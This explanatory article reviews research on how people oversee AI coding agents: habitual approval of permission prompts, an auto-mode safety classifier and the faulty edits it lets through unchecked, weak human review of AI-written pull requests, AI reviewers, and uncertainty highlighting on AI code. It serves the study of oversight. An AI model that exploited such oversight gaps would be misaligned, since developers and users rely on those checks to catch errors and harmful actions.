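In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default (people could give more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, since people tend not to notice a habit forming.

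Interviewees described how this happens. One worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing the same kinds of request again and again. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a fast tool. A third said they had three hours to deliver some work and read none of it.

Most respondents said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) or when a request is unexpected (63.6%). If they do this reliably, skimming other requests does little harm. But a developer has to read enough of a prompt to notice that it is unusual, and Anthropic's testers mostly failed to do that.

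Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A tool that learned from past approvals might infer that a developer is happy for scripts to write to the customer database, when the developer approved those requests because they were tired.

### Experienced users approve less by hand and interrupt more

Anthropic's report from February 2026 gives a more favourable account of what happens to attention. It found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions this had passed 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupted Claude rose from 5% to around 9%. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.)

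Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each step and experienced users watch the work and step in when something needs correcting. A more mechanical explanation for part of the rise is that users who have turned off prompts can no longer object by declining one, so they have to interrupt instead, possibly after the command has run.

Interruptions don't always catch mistakes, either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users don't intervene in more than 90% of steps. The figures show that some experienced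 users are still watching, but not how many dangerous actions they would stop.

### Writing the rules in advance

If people stop reading permission prompts, they could instead decide beforehand what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

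One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let 8 harmless actions through and passed the other 10 to the person, including all 7 that went too far. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model filters first | Rules written in advance |
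| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The group with rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. After adjustment, its blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group with manual approval for every action (confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The gap with the filtered group was less certain and was no longer statistically significant after a stricter correction for multiple comparisons.

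The rules had little effect because people rarely used them to settle decisions in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, which they then approved. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 at the prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Participants may have wanted some of these extras. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which counted as excessive because nobody had asked for it. But that doesn't explain every approval, because participants also approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they had said before the session that the assistant should never take.

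It isn't clear why people with rules said yes more often, because Yan didn't collect their reasons and the three designs differed in several ways. Some participants may have felt that setting rules had already made them safe. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them.

In this experiment, filtering out routine prompts did not make people stricter. Seven of the ten prompts shown to the filtered group concerned actions that went too far, and the group approved 46% of those, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt.

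Participants in all three groups still stopped a far larger share of unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Unwanted actions were also common in Yan's experiment, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session of routine ones. Either difference could contribute to the gap, but neither experiment separates their effects.

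### Letting a classifier answer

Auto mode changes which decisions reach a person. Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review by a classifier. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, and looks for those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, Claude usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

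The faulty date line would pass through all of this. The agent writes it inside the project folder, and the classifier doesn't check edits there because developers can review them later with version control. The classifier would check the command that imports the customers, but it flags actions the user didn't authorise, and this user had asked for the import.

The developer's next chance to find the bug is when reviewing the finished change. There may also be more changes to review. Anthropic reports that people on Team and Enterprise plans who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, although the keenest users may have been the first to switch.

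## How well can people review whole changes written by AI?

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written pull requests than with human-written ones, but records from open-source projects suggest otherwise. When a person submitted a pull request made with an AI agent and the project merged it, usually nobody else had commented on it. None of the studies below counts how many bugs reviewers miss in real AI-written pull requests, so the evidence on review quality is mostly indirect.

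### Why a whole change is harder to judge than a completion

A developer who accepts a completion knows what the new line is for because they have just been working on the code around it, but a reviewer who opens a 600-line pull request first has to work out what the code is for. With twenty minutes, the reviewer has two seconds per line, and the date line looks no more suspicious than the rest.

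In an experiment reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed revisions to code. Labelling a revision as AI-written made no detectable difference, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

Oversized changes seem to be getting more common. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. Of those who answered the question, 47% said the pull requests they reviewed were too large at least half the time. 60% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13% said it happened less often.

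The reviewer may also find that nobody can explain the code. Normally a reviewer who doesn't understand a line asks the author, but an author who hasn't read the agent's code can't answer. One developer reported being told, "AI just did this and I left it like that." In the survey, 49% said authors were more often unable to explain a change than before, and 26% said less often.

Oddly, pull request descriptions seem to have improved. Only 20% of developers said that descriptions lacked needed context more often than before, while 47% said less often. But an agent could write a clear, accurate summary of the date function even if no one on the team had considered which century a customer was born in.

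Reviewers also lose some of the hints they used to rely on. Several people told Newman and colleagues that they used to decide how closely to read code partly by who wrote it. One now gives every pull request the scrutiny he would give an intern's, because he can't tell how much of it the author has checked. Tidy code is also a weaker sign of care than it was. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 158 reviewers explained why they found AI-written pull requests harder to approve. Of these, 41% mentioned code that ignores the project's context, such as its business rules or undocumented constraints, and 29% described code that looks convincing but is wrong.

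### Oversight can begin before there is anything to review

Reviewing the finished change is only one way to oversee an agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers described four forms of oversight: control in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and later review.

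Control in advance means setting limits and giving standing instructions before the agent gets a task. For example, developers listed files the agent must never delete, or kept a document in the project that explained how the code was organised. A sentence in that document saying that customers' birth years go back to 1930 might have prevented the date bug. Some developers put a lot of work into these instructions, while others kept the default settings.

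In joint planning, the developer and the agent agree on an approach before the agent writes the code. Developers questioned the agent's proposals, broke the work into small pieces that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the few most important lines themselves. They did this partly to save time, since a plan is easier to change than finished code. It is hard to know what to spell out. For example, someone who has worked with the customer records for years may not think to mention that some customers are over sixty.

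Developers rarely monitored agents live. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked at it usually skimmed. Developers tended to notice trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. When correcting an agent midway didn't work, one developer stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that much of this is because the tasks were small and the agent finished before there was much to watch. The interviews, from July and August 2025, can't show how people oversee an agent that works for hours.

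Developers talked about later review more than any other form. They found it tiring because they hadn't written the code and weren't familiar with it. Each correction added more work because the agent might change something else while making the fix, so the developer had to read the whole change again.

The developers coped by taking shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it. Others skimmed the summary or the names of the functions. Developers often simply trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit".

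That last case is a problem for any rule that only requires a human to read the code. He did read it, but he couldn't have recognised many of the mistakes that an experienced Go programmer would look for.

### Passing tests as proof of correct code

Another shortcut was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer always asked the agent to run the tests and show the results, because results are easier to review than code. Another argued that nobody would have to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the product needed.

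This argument has some merit, because a good set of tests can be shorter and easier to understand than the program, and a computer can rerun them after every change. But the argument depends on the tests being complete, and an agent that writes both the code and the tests may make the same mistaken assumption in both, as happened with the date function.

Let p again be the probability that a change is right, and let d be the share of faulty changes that the tests would expose. If correct changes always pass, the probability that a change is faulty even though it passed is

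(1 − p) × (1 − d) / [(1 − p) × (1 − d) + p]

Suppose 5% of changes are faulty. If tests expose 80% of the faulty ones, about 1% of the changes that pass will still be faulty. If the tests share most of the agent's assumptions and expose only 20%, that figure is about 4%, but the reviewer sees the same passing result.

Sound tests can also miss a fault because they cover the wrong part of the program. One of the Microsoft developers described an AI-written change that fixed the original problem but introduced a fault in the way almost everyone views their mail. The team noticed the fault only after merging the change.

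### Reviewers say they ask for more from AI

Most of the 239 practitioners who answered the survey in *Plausible Is Not Enough* would not accept passing tests as enough. The survey put matching questions to the same people about pull requests by human developers and pull requests generated mainly by AI. As well as the lower initial trust that 64.9% of them reported, their answers differed on when they would approve a change:

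| Reviewer's answer | Human-written | AI-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are the usual ground for approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Own reasoning through the critical cases is the usual ground | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block the change if part of it stayed in doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve it and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

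Reviewers' blocking decisions are the clearest sign of caution. When one part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in the time available, they were more than twice as likely to block the change if an AI had written it.

Reviewers' increased reliance on their own reasoning is harder to judge. They can only reason through the cases they think of, even if having to be personally convinced sounds like a stricter standard. For the date function, a reviewer might consider an empty cell, a thirteenth month and 29 February, get all three right, and approve the change without thinking of anyone born in 1962. A developer who ran the function on the real spreadsheet would be more likely to notice that case, even with less careful reasoning.

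For complicated logic, more reviewers said they run or inspect tests on AI-written changes (65.0%) than on human-written ones (52.1%). More also said they rewrite part of the logic themselves as a check (20.5% compared with 11.1%). The question about approval allowed only one answer, so many who chose their own reasoning presumably still run the tests but don't consider a pass sufficient.

Reviewers also care about who will be responsible for the code. In the survey, 29.3% of respondents said unclear ownership was a common reason to pause a review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same survey, reports that AI authorship alone didn't lead reviewers to reject a change. Reviewers were more willing to spend time on a change if it was limited in scope, came with evidence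 beyond the automatic checks, and had a responsive person behind it who would maintain the code.

All of these answers are statements about what people would do. Asking about human and AI changes side by side may also have encouraged respondents to contrast them, although half gave the same main reason for approval in both cases.

### In practice, longer looks and fewer comments

An eye-tracking experiment gives some support to the claim that reviewers pay more attention to AI-written code. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, had 32 practitioners review four short Python files. People had written all the code before October 2021, but the researchers labelled some parts as the output of a fictional AI tool. Each part carried the label for some reviewers and not for others, so differences in the code couldn't explain the results.

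Reviewers looked longer at the labelled code. The label added about 15 seconds (60%) for one 25-line passage but made little difference for the shortest passages. Khojah and colleagues also measured how far the eyes jumped between resting points, on the theory that people make shorter jumps when they read more closely. The label didn't change this distance. Many reviewers said they had checked the labelled code more thoroughly, but the researchers conclude that reviewers spent more time on it without reading it in more detail.

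That conclusion may be a little harsh. Someone who reads a line carefully three times makes jumps of about the same length as someone who reads it once, but the extra readings might still reveal a bug. But some of the extra time may have had little to do with distrust. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 reviewers said they used it, some by going back and forth between the two. The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't score who found them, so we can't tell from the experiment whether longer looks led to better reviews.

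It also had a reviewer in every session, which real projects often don't. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) sorted pull requests from more than 2,000 popular open-source projects into those a person opened with an AI agent's help, those an agent opened from its own account, and those with no sign of an agent. They then checked whether a human other than whoever opened each pull request had reviewed it or commented on it. The figures below are for merged pull requests, and the percentages are calculated from the paper's counts. A "newcomer" is a contributor with no earlier code in the project, and an "established developer" is in the top half of contributors who have earlier code there.

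| Who opened the pull request | No feedback from another person | Average time to merge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomer with an AI agent | 87% | 0.18 days |
| Newcomer without one | 23% | 3.68 days |
| Established developer with an AI agent | 61% | 1.03 days |
| Established developer without one | 15% | 2.32 days |
| AI agent from its own account | 2% | 2.42 days |

Across all contributors, 79.0% of the merged pull requests by a person and an agent received no outside feedback, compared with 19.8% of those by people alone. Newcomers' changes made with an agent were merged after about four hours on average and got less feedback than those of established developers. This is surprising because projects usually check newcomers' code more closely, and these reviewers did so when no AI was involved.

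The simplest explanation is that the changes were easier. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may have used agents mostly for small, simple jobs, and they didn't compare tasks of equal difficulty. They also didn't link usernames belonging to the same person, so some "newcomers" may have been core developers with a second account.

The last row of the table suggests another explanation for part of the gap between 2% and 87%, which could come from whose account opened the pull request rather than how carefully anyone read the code. When an agent opens a pull request from its own account, a comment from the developer who gave it the task counts as outside feedback. When the same developer opens the pull request under their own name, these figures don't count their reading of the code, whether they read every line before submitting it or none.

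Still, a project that merges such a change without a second reader relies entirely on the submitter to check it. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues show how much that checking can vary.

Reviewers who comment on AI-written code may have more to say about it. Rahman and colleagues report that Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion when an AI had written the code. This fits with the open-source figures if projects accept many AI-written changes with little review and spend longer than usual on the ones that catch a reviewer's attention.

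### What happens when an AI reviews first

Many teams now have an AI comment on a pull request before a person reads it. The AI could find issues the person would have missed, but it could also give the person a reason to stop looking. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, who wrote 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs. The programs contained 48 planted issues, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors.

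A third of the reviews started from scratch, and another third started from a review by GPT-4, which the developer could edit, add to or delete. The rest started from a review that listed every planted issue. The developers believed this review was generated automatically, but the researchers had written it and used ChatGPT to rephrase it.

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. The developers who started from them ended with a median of 50%, the same as those who started from scratch. They found few of the issues GPT-4 had missed. One issue it missed was a function that was supposed to convert numbers to hexadecimal (base 16) but used base 8.

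Developers who started from GPT-4's review also looked beyond it. Their final reviews contained 11.8 issues on average, 7.1 from GPT-4 and 4.7 of their own. Developers who started from scratch reported 7.7. Some of those would have been issues that GPT-4 also raised, so the drop from 7.7 to 4.7 exaggerates how much less people searched when they had GPT-4's review.

The effect is clearer across reviewers. Together, the reviews that began with GPT-4's comments covered 371 different lines of code, and the manual ones covered 484. An individual review covered about as many lines either way, but the manual reviewers differed more in which lines they picked. This matters for teams that ask two people to approve a change. If both start from the same AI comments, they are more likely to overlook the same line, and the second person adds less protection. (Tufano and colleagues recorded comments and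 activity in the editor, not eye movements, so developers may have read other lines and had nothing to say about them.)

GPT-4 is now an old model, so its 42% is a poor guide to what current tools can find. The condition with the complete review is more relevant today because it imitates an AI that catches every planted problem. Developers kept nearly all of its comments, but they didn't finish significantly faster than people starting from scratch, and they weren't more confident in the result. They still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

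In Tufano's experiment, showing reviewers the AI's review first narrowed what they commented on. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing it only after the person has submitted their own comments, but developers may not like that order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared a tool that offered its review at the start with one that answered questions on request, at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Developers generally preferred to have the AI's review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

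### What AI reviewers catch and miss

In 2026, AI reviewers seem to do best with problems that are visible in the code and have a standard fix. In the security study by Mousavi and colleagues, for example, Copilot's reviews fixed nearly all the problems with encryption standards but missed several security holes in the more complicated Gmail program.

In a survey of Microsoft developers by Newman and colleagues, 54% said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time. At least as often, 53% found the comments too wordy or complex, 42% saw nitpicking and 35% saw inaccurate comments. One developer had seen people introduce a new problem by changing their code to follow a wrong comment that sounded sensible.

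The 54% figure covers only the omissions that developers noticed, so it excludes bugs that both the AI and the developer missed. It also doesn't show how many issues were missing from each review, and a review that finds nine out of ten important problems still counts as incomplete.

Some of the mistakes came from missing information. Among developers, 32% said the AI often lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, and 28% said it often lacked code or documentation outside the pull request. An AI reviewer could warn that two-digit years are ambiguous just by reading the date function. But it would need the spreadsheet, or a note from somebody who had seen it, to detect that the function gives the wrong century for actual customers.

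### Popular with reviewers, who still struggle to keep up

Despite these complaints, Microsoft's developers generally like AI review. In the same survey, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse, while 68% said it made them faster and 11% said slower. The survey also found that 82% had personally used AI to review code, and four in five of those did so at least half the time.

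Newman and colleagues found no evidence that people who use AI for review have less difficulty keeping up with incoming pull requests, as they should if it saves so much effort. They tested this in four ways, such as comparing people who had used AI for review with those who hadn't, and frequent users with occasional ones. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

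This doesn't mean AI review makes the problem worse, because developers with the longest queues have the most reason to try it. One of those interviewed had built a review agent because he could have spent eight hours a day on reviews alone. Such developers might well be even further behind without it. A single survey can't show whether AI is helping them or making no difference. Only 9% of the developers contacted gave usable answers, so those with strong views may also be overrepresented.

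The reported gains in speed could also be partly mistaken. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had saved them time on tasks where it had slowed them down, and Tufano's developers saved no significant time even with a complete list of the planted issues. The gains could also be real but too small, if agents produce pull requests faster than AI helps people review them. Among the Microsoft developers, 56% said that keeping up had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, and 22% said it had become easier.

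Forty-six percent of them said that when they relied on AI in a review, they worried at least half the time that they had not checked enough themselves.

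## Can the tool show which parts of its code are likely to be wrong?

The tool can show only roughly which parts of its code are likely to be wrong. Researchers can estimate which lines of AI-written code are more likely than others to need changing, but marking code based on those estimates would flag a lot of correct code and miss many errors. In an experiment with 30 programmers, marking the words to which the model had given a low probability didn't help. Marking words that other programmers had needed to change did seem to help, but this is possible only for code that somebody has already repaired.

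Accurately marking the lines most likely to be wrong would help reviewers. If a tool could narrow a 600-line pull request to 30 lines that contained most of the errors, a reviewer with twenty minutes could spend 40 seconds on each line instead of two.

### Token probability

A language model writes code in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, then picks one, usually one of the most likely. The token probability is the probability of the token it picked. A tool can show this number with almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates it.

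A token's probability measures how predictable it is, and predictable code can be wrong. Suppose the model is naming the variable that holds a customer's date of birth. `birth_date`, `dob`, `date_of_birth` and `born` would all work, and if the model splits the probability evenly among them, whichever name it picks gets 0.25. Next it writes the pattern for "day, month, two-digit year", which is the usual way to read dates like 14/05/87, so each token might have a probability close to 1. A display that marked low probabilities would then mark the harmless name but not the faulty date pattern.

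Token probabilities can be accurate for the next token without being a reliable estimate of whether the finished line works. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) found that Codex's probabilities matched how often it predicted the next token exactly. They also had older models fill in missing lines in real Python projects, then ran each project's tests. When the tokens in a line had an average probability above 90%, only 52% of the lines passed. That is better than GPT-3.5's overall rate of about a third, so the probabilities carried some information, but anyone who read them as the chance of working code would have trusted the code far too much.

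### How to score a forecast of errors

When a well-calibrated tool gives lines a 30% chance of needing an edit, about 30% of them do need one. But calibration alone isn't enough to show a developer where to look. If one line in five needs an edit, a tool can be perfectly calibrated by giving every line a 20% chance.

The Brier score measures how far the stated probabilities are from what happened. Let p be the stated chance that a line needs an edit, and let o be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Then

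Brier score = average of (p − o)² over all lines

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose a function has ten lines, two of which need editing, and the tool gives those two a 0.7 chance of an edit and the other eight a 0.1 chance. The Brier score is (2 × 0.3² + 8 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.026.

To know whether 0.026 is good, compare it with the score of the lazy tool that gives every line the overall rate r. That reference score is r × (1 − r), which here is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The skill score is the improvement over it:

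skill = (reference − Brier) / reference

In the example, the score is (0.16 − 0.026) / 0.16, or about 0.84. Perfect forecasts score 1, the lazy tool scores 0, and any worse tool scores below 0.

Researchers also report the expected calibration error. They group the lines by stated probability, find the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the share of lines that needed an edit, and average the gaps, weighting each by group size. In the example, the gap is 0.3 for the two bad lines and 0.1 for the eight good ones, so the expected calibration error is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14. The lazy tool would score a perfect 0. Because this measure can give a useless forecast a better score than a useful one, skill is the better guide to whether marks would help anyone.

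Real skill scores are much lower than 0.84. Spiess and colleagues mention that Germany's weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that the news site FiveThirtyEight scored about 0.13 for its forecasts of World Cup matches. I'd be careful with that comparison, because even a weak weather forecast is worth having when nobody can check tomorrow's weather today, whereas a developer can often run the code to check it.

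Some raw scores contain useful information but are consistently too high or too low. Platt scaling corrects this by fitting a curve to examples whose correctness is already known:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w × s + b))

Here s is the raw score, and the fitting procedure chooses w and b. For GPT-3.5's line completions, rescaling raised the skill of average token probability from −0.87 to 0.08. But if the raw score contains no information, rescaling moves every forecast to the overall rate, which gives an expected calibration error near zero and no skill.

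The fitted curve may not suit other kinds of coding tasks either. When Spiess and colleagues fitted a curve to line completions and applied it to whole functions, average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28.

### Thirty programmers and two kinds of marks

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues ran the main experiment on marking uncertain code, reported in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023). They asked 30 employees of a large American technology company to repair three short, faulty Python programs written by Codex. One was meant to check whether a number's only prime factors were 2, 3 and 5, another to write a number in base 7, and the third to find the most common word in a paragraph, ignoring a list of banned words. Participants had up to ten minutes for each program and could run a set of tests at any time.

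Each person repaired one program with no marks, one with highlights on low-probability tokens, and one with highlights on tokens that a programmer was likely to edit. The researchers randomised the order of the programs and which highlights each program had. They chose the cut-offs so that each kind of highlighting covered about 200 characters across the three programs.

To find the likely edits, the researchers had nine other programmers repair the code beforehand, six for each program. The resulting "edit model" highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed.

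The base 7 program put an unwanted "0" on the end of every answer. The edit model highlighted only that "0", while the low-probability method highlighted correct words such as "if", "else" and "return".

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per program | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
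| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

People were clearly faster with likely edits highlighted than with low-probability tokens highlighted (p = 0.003). The evidence that highlighting likely edits made people faster than no highlighting is weaker (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed could be due to chance (p = 0.145).

The ten-minute limit makes these figures harder to interpret. Anyone who ran out of time counts as having taken ten minutes, so the averages probably understate how much the highlights on likely edits sped people up. For two of the three programs, everyone who finished before time ran out passed all the tests, whatever highlights they had. The 50% accuracy figure therefore mostly reflects more people finishing, and is not separate evidence that the highlights led to better code.

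Highlighting the likely-edit tokens made participants more likely to change them. They left 35% of these tokens untouched when they were highlighted, compared with 54% when they were not. Highlighting low-probability tokens made little difference, with 74% left untouched when highlighted and 77% when not. One participant said of the low-probability highlights that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

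These results are a best case for the edit model, because it only had to mark code that other people had just repaired. A real product would have to predict edits to code that nobody had seen before. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training it on records of how developers edit completions, which companies already collect. But developers don't edit errors they never notice, so the model would learn to leave those errors unmarked. From the date line, for example, it could learn not to mark two-digit years.

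### Developers may trust whatever has no mark

Deleting the highlighted "0" made the base 7 program pass every test. But the program still failed on an edge case that the tests didn't cover, because it had no code to handle that case.

Three of the nine people who saw likely edits highlighted submitted the program with this fault. They submitted it after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 minutes for people who made the same mistake with low-probability highlights and 7.5 minutes for those with no highlights. They may have fixed what was highlighted and stopped looking for other errors.

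This evidence is weak. Three of the ten people who saw low-probability highlights made the same mistake, as did two of the eleven who saw no highlights, so the highlights didn't clearly make it more common. Only the speed differed, and that comparison included just eight people in total. Vasconcelos and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

In the interviews, several participants said they took the absence of highlights as a sign that the code was correct, which would be a new cause of omission errors. Missing code is also a problem because there are no characters to highlight. The date function, for example, lacks a rule about which century a customer was born in, and a tool could only point to the place where the rule should go. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest notes in the margin for such cases.

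Participants also saw some alternative designs. They generally disliked a single score for the whole program, because it didn't help them find the error. Nearly everyone objected to seeing exact probabilities, which they found hard to interpret and didn't have time to study. Some liked darker shading for more doubtful code, and some wanted marks on whole lines or blocks instead of single tokens. Many asked for an explanation of why the code was doubtful. Participants rated even the highlights of likely edits only 3.9 out of 7 on average, partly because they didn't know whether to delete the marked text, change it or add something.

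### Estimating errors line by line

Newer methods are designed to estimate the chance of an error in code that nobody has repaired yet. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) compared several of them on functions written by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a much smaller open model.

First they needed to know which lines were wrong. They ran each function's tests and, when a function failed, had two stronger models repair it with as few changes as possible. They kept the smallest repair that passed every test, and counted a line as wrong if the repair changed it. When neither model could fix the code, the researchers compared it with a known correct solution if one existed. These labels are approximate, since a smaller repair might exist and the tests might miss a bug.

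They then tried three main alternatives to token probability:

- **Probes.** While a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, known as its internal states. A probe is a small program that learns to predict errors from those numbers. Gros and Devanbu had no access to GPT-4o's internal states, so they fed its code to smaller Qwen models and trained probes on theirs.
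- **Several samples.** They had the model write the function five more times, with more randomness, and compared the results with the original. A token that reappeared in three of the five versions got a confidence of 3/5, and a line got the average for its tokens.
- **Asking the model.** They showed the model its own code and asked for a number between 0 and 1 for each line, after some written reasoning.

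The skill scores below are for lines of GPT-4o's code. The last column covers only functions from popular GitHub projects, the most realistic of the four problem sets. For that column, the researchers trained the probes on the other three sets.

| Method | All problems, raw | All problems, rescaled | GitHub projects, rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest token probability in the line | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
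| Five more samples | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Asking the model | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Probe on a model with 0.5 billion parameters | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Probe on a model with 7 billion parameters | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Probes reached a skill of about 0.2 when their training data included similar problems. The smaller probe did nearly as well as the larger one, which is encouraging because a small model could run on a developer's own computer and check code written by a much bigger one. But on project code of a kind they hadn't trained on, the probes' skill fell to 0.08 or less.

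Some of the 0.2 might also come from distinguishing hard problems from easy ones. GPT-4o solved 85% of the problems in one set and 24% in another. A probe could gain skill by giving every line of a function that looks hard a high chance of error, without locating the bad line. The drop on unfamiliar code is consistent with this, but it may instead be because probes transfer badly.

Comparing samples worked best on the GitHub functions, with a skill of 0.19. The method needs more computation, although the tool can generate the samples in parallel. Its scores also need rescaling with labelled examples, since its skill on those functions was slightly below zero without it. It can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If all five new versions of the date function used the same two-digit pattern, the tool would report full agreement on the faulty line.

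Gros and Devanbu warn that they had no separate set of problems for a final test, so their results may be somewhat optimistic. Errors were also harder to predict in code from the better model, GPT-4o, where the best probe scored 0.22, compared with 0.33 on Qwen's code. The researchers suggest that Qwen's mistakes were more frequent and perhaps more obvious. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend, but if it holds, errors in code from today's models could be even harder to predict.

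### One score for a whole revision

Token probability seems more useful when a model is changing existing code. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, had 14 open models fix bugs, close security holes and carry out reviewers' comments. They compared five ways to turn each revision's token probabilities into a single score. After rescaling, using the lowest token probability in the revision worked best overall.

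Averages did badly because most of a revision copies the old code. Suppose a revision has 200 tokens, of which 199 have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.3. The average is still about 0.99, but the lowest value is 0.3, at the one doubtful choice. When a model writes a function from scratch, it makes many more free choices, such as names. That may be why the lowest token probability in a line did poorly for Gros and Devanbu.

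The same difficulty arose when the models had to carry out reviewers' comments. There can be several good ways to address a comment, so a model's code may have a low probability only because other versions would also work. A single rescaling curve left most models badly calibrated on this task. Lin and colleagues got better results by grouping similar examples and fitting a curve to each group, although they chose the grouping settings that scored best on the test data.

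They report Brier scores but not skill. For the best-performing model on each task, the figures imply a skill of roughly 0.17 for bug fixes, 0.12 for reviewers' comments and 0.04 for security fixes. The first two tasks use a strict test, counting a revision as correct only if it matches the developers' own fix, and the third relies on an automatic security scanner. None of the 14 models is current. Even with a good score of this kind, a reviewer would know which change to read first but not which of its lines are likely to be wrong.

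### What a skill of 0.2 would look like

Suppose 20 of 100 lines are wrong, and a well-calibrated tool with a skill of 0.2 marks the 20 lines it rates as most doubtful. At best, about 11 of the marked lines would be wrong. The other 9 would be false alarms, and the tool would miss 9 errors.

The calculation uses the fact that, for a calibrated forecast, skill equals the variance of the stated probabilities divided by r × (1 − r). For a given skill, the tool catches the most errors with its 20 marks if it gives every marked line one probability and every unmarked line another. With a skill of 0.2, those probabilities are 56% and 11%.

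| Skill | Marked lines that are wrong | False alarms | Errors without a mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (marks at random) | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.08 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.84 | 19 | 1 | 1 |

Eleven out of 20 is much better than chance, and a developer with time to check only 20 lines should start with the marked ones. Skipping the rest is harder to justify. If a check finds 80% of errors and a missed bug loses the developer 10 minutes, it is worth spending up to 4.5 minutes checking a marked line and about 50 seconds checking an unmarked one. If a missed bug loses two hours, even an unmarked line is worth checking for more than 10 minutes.

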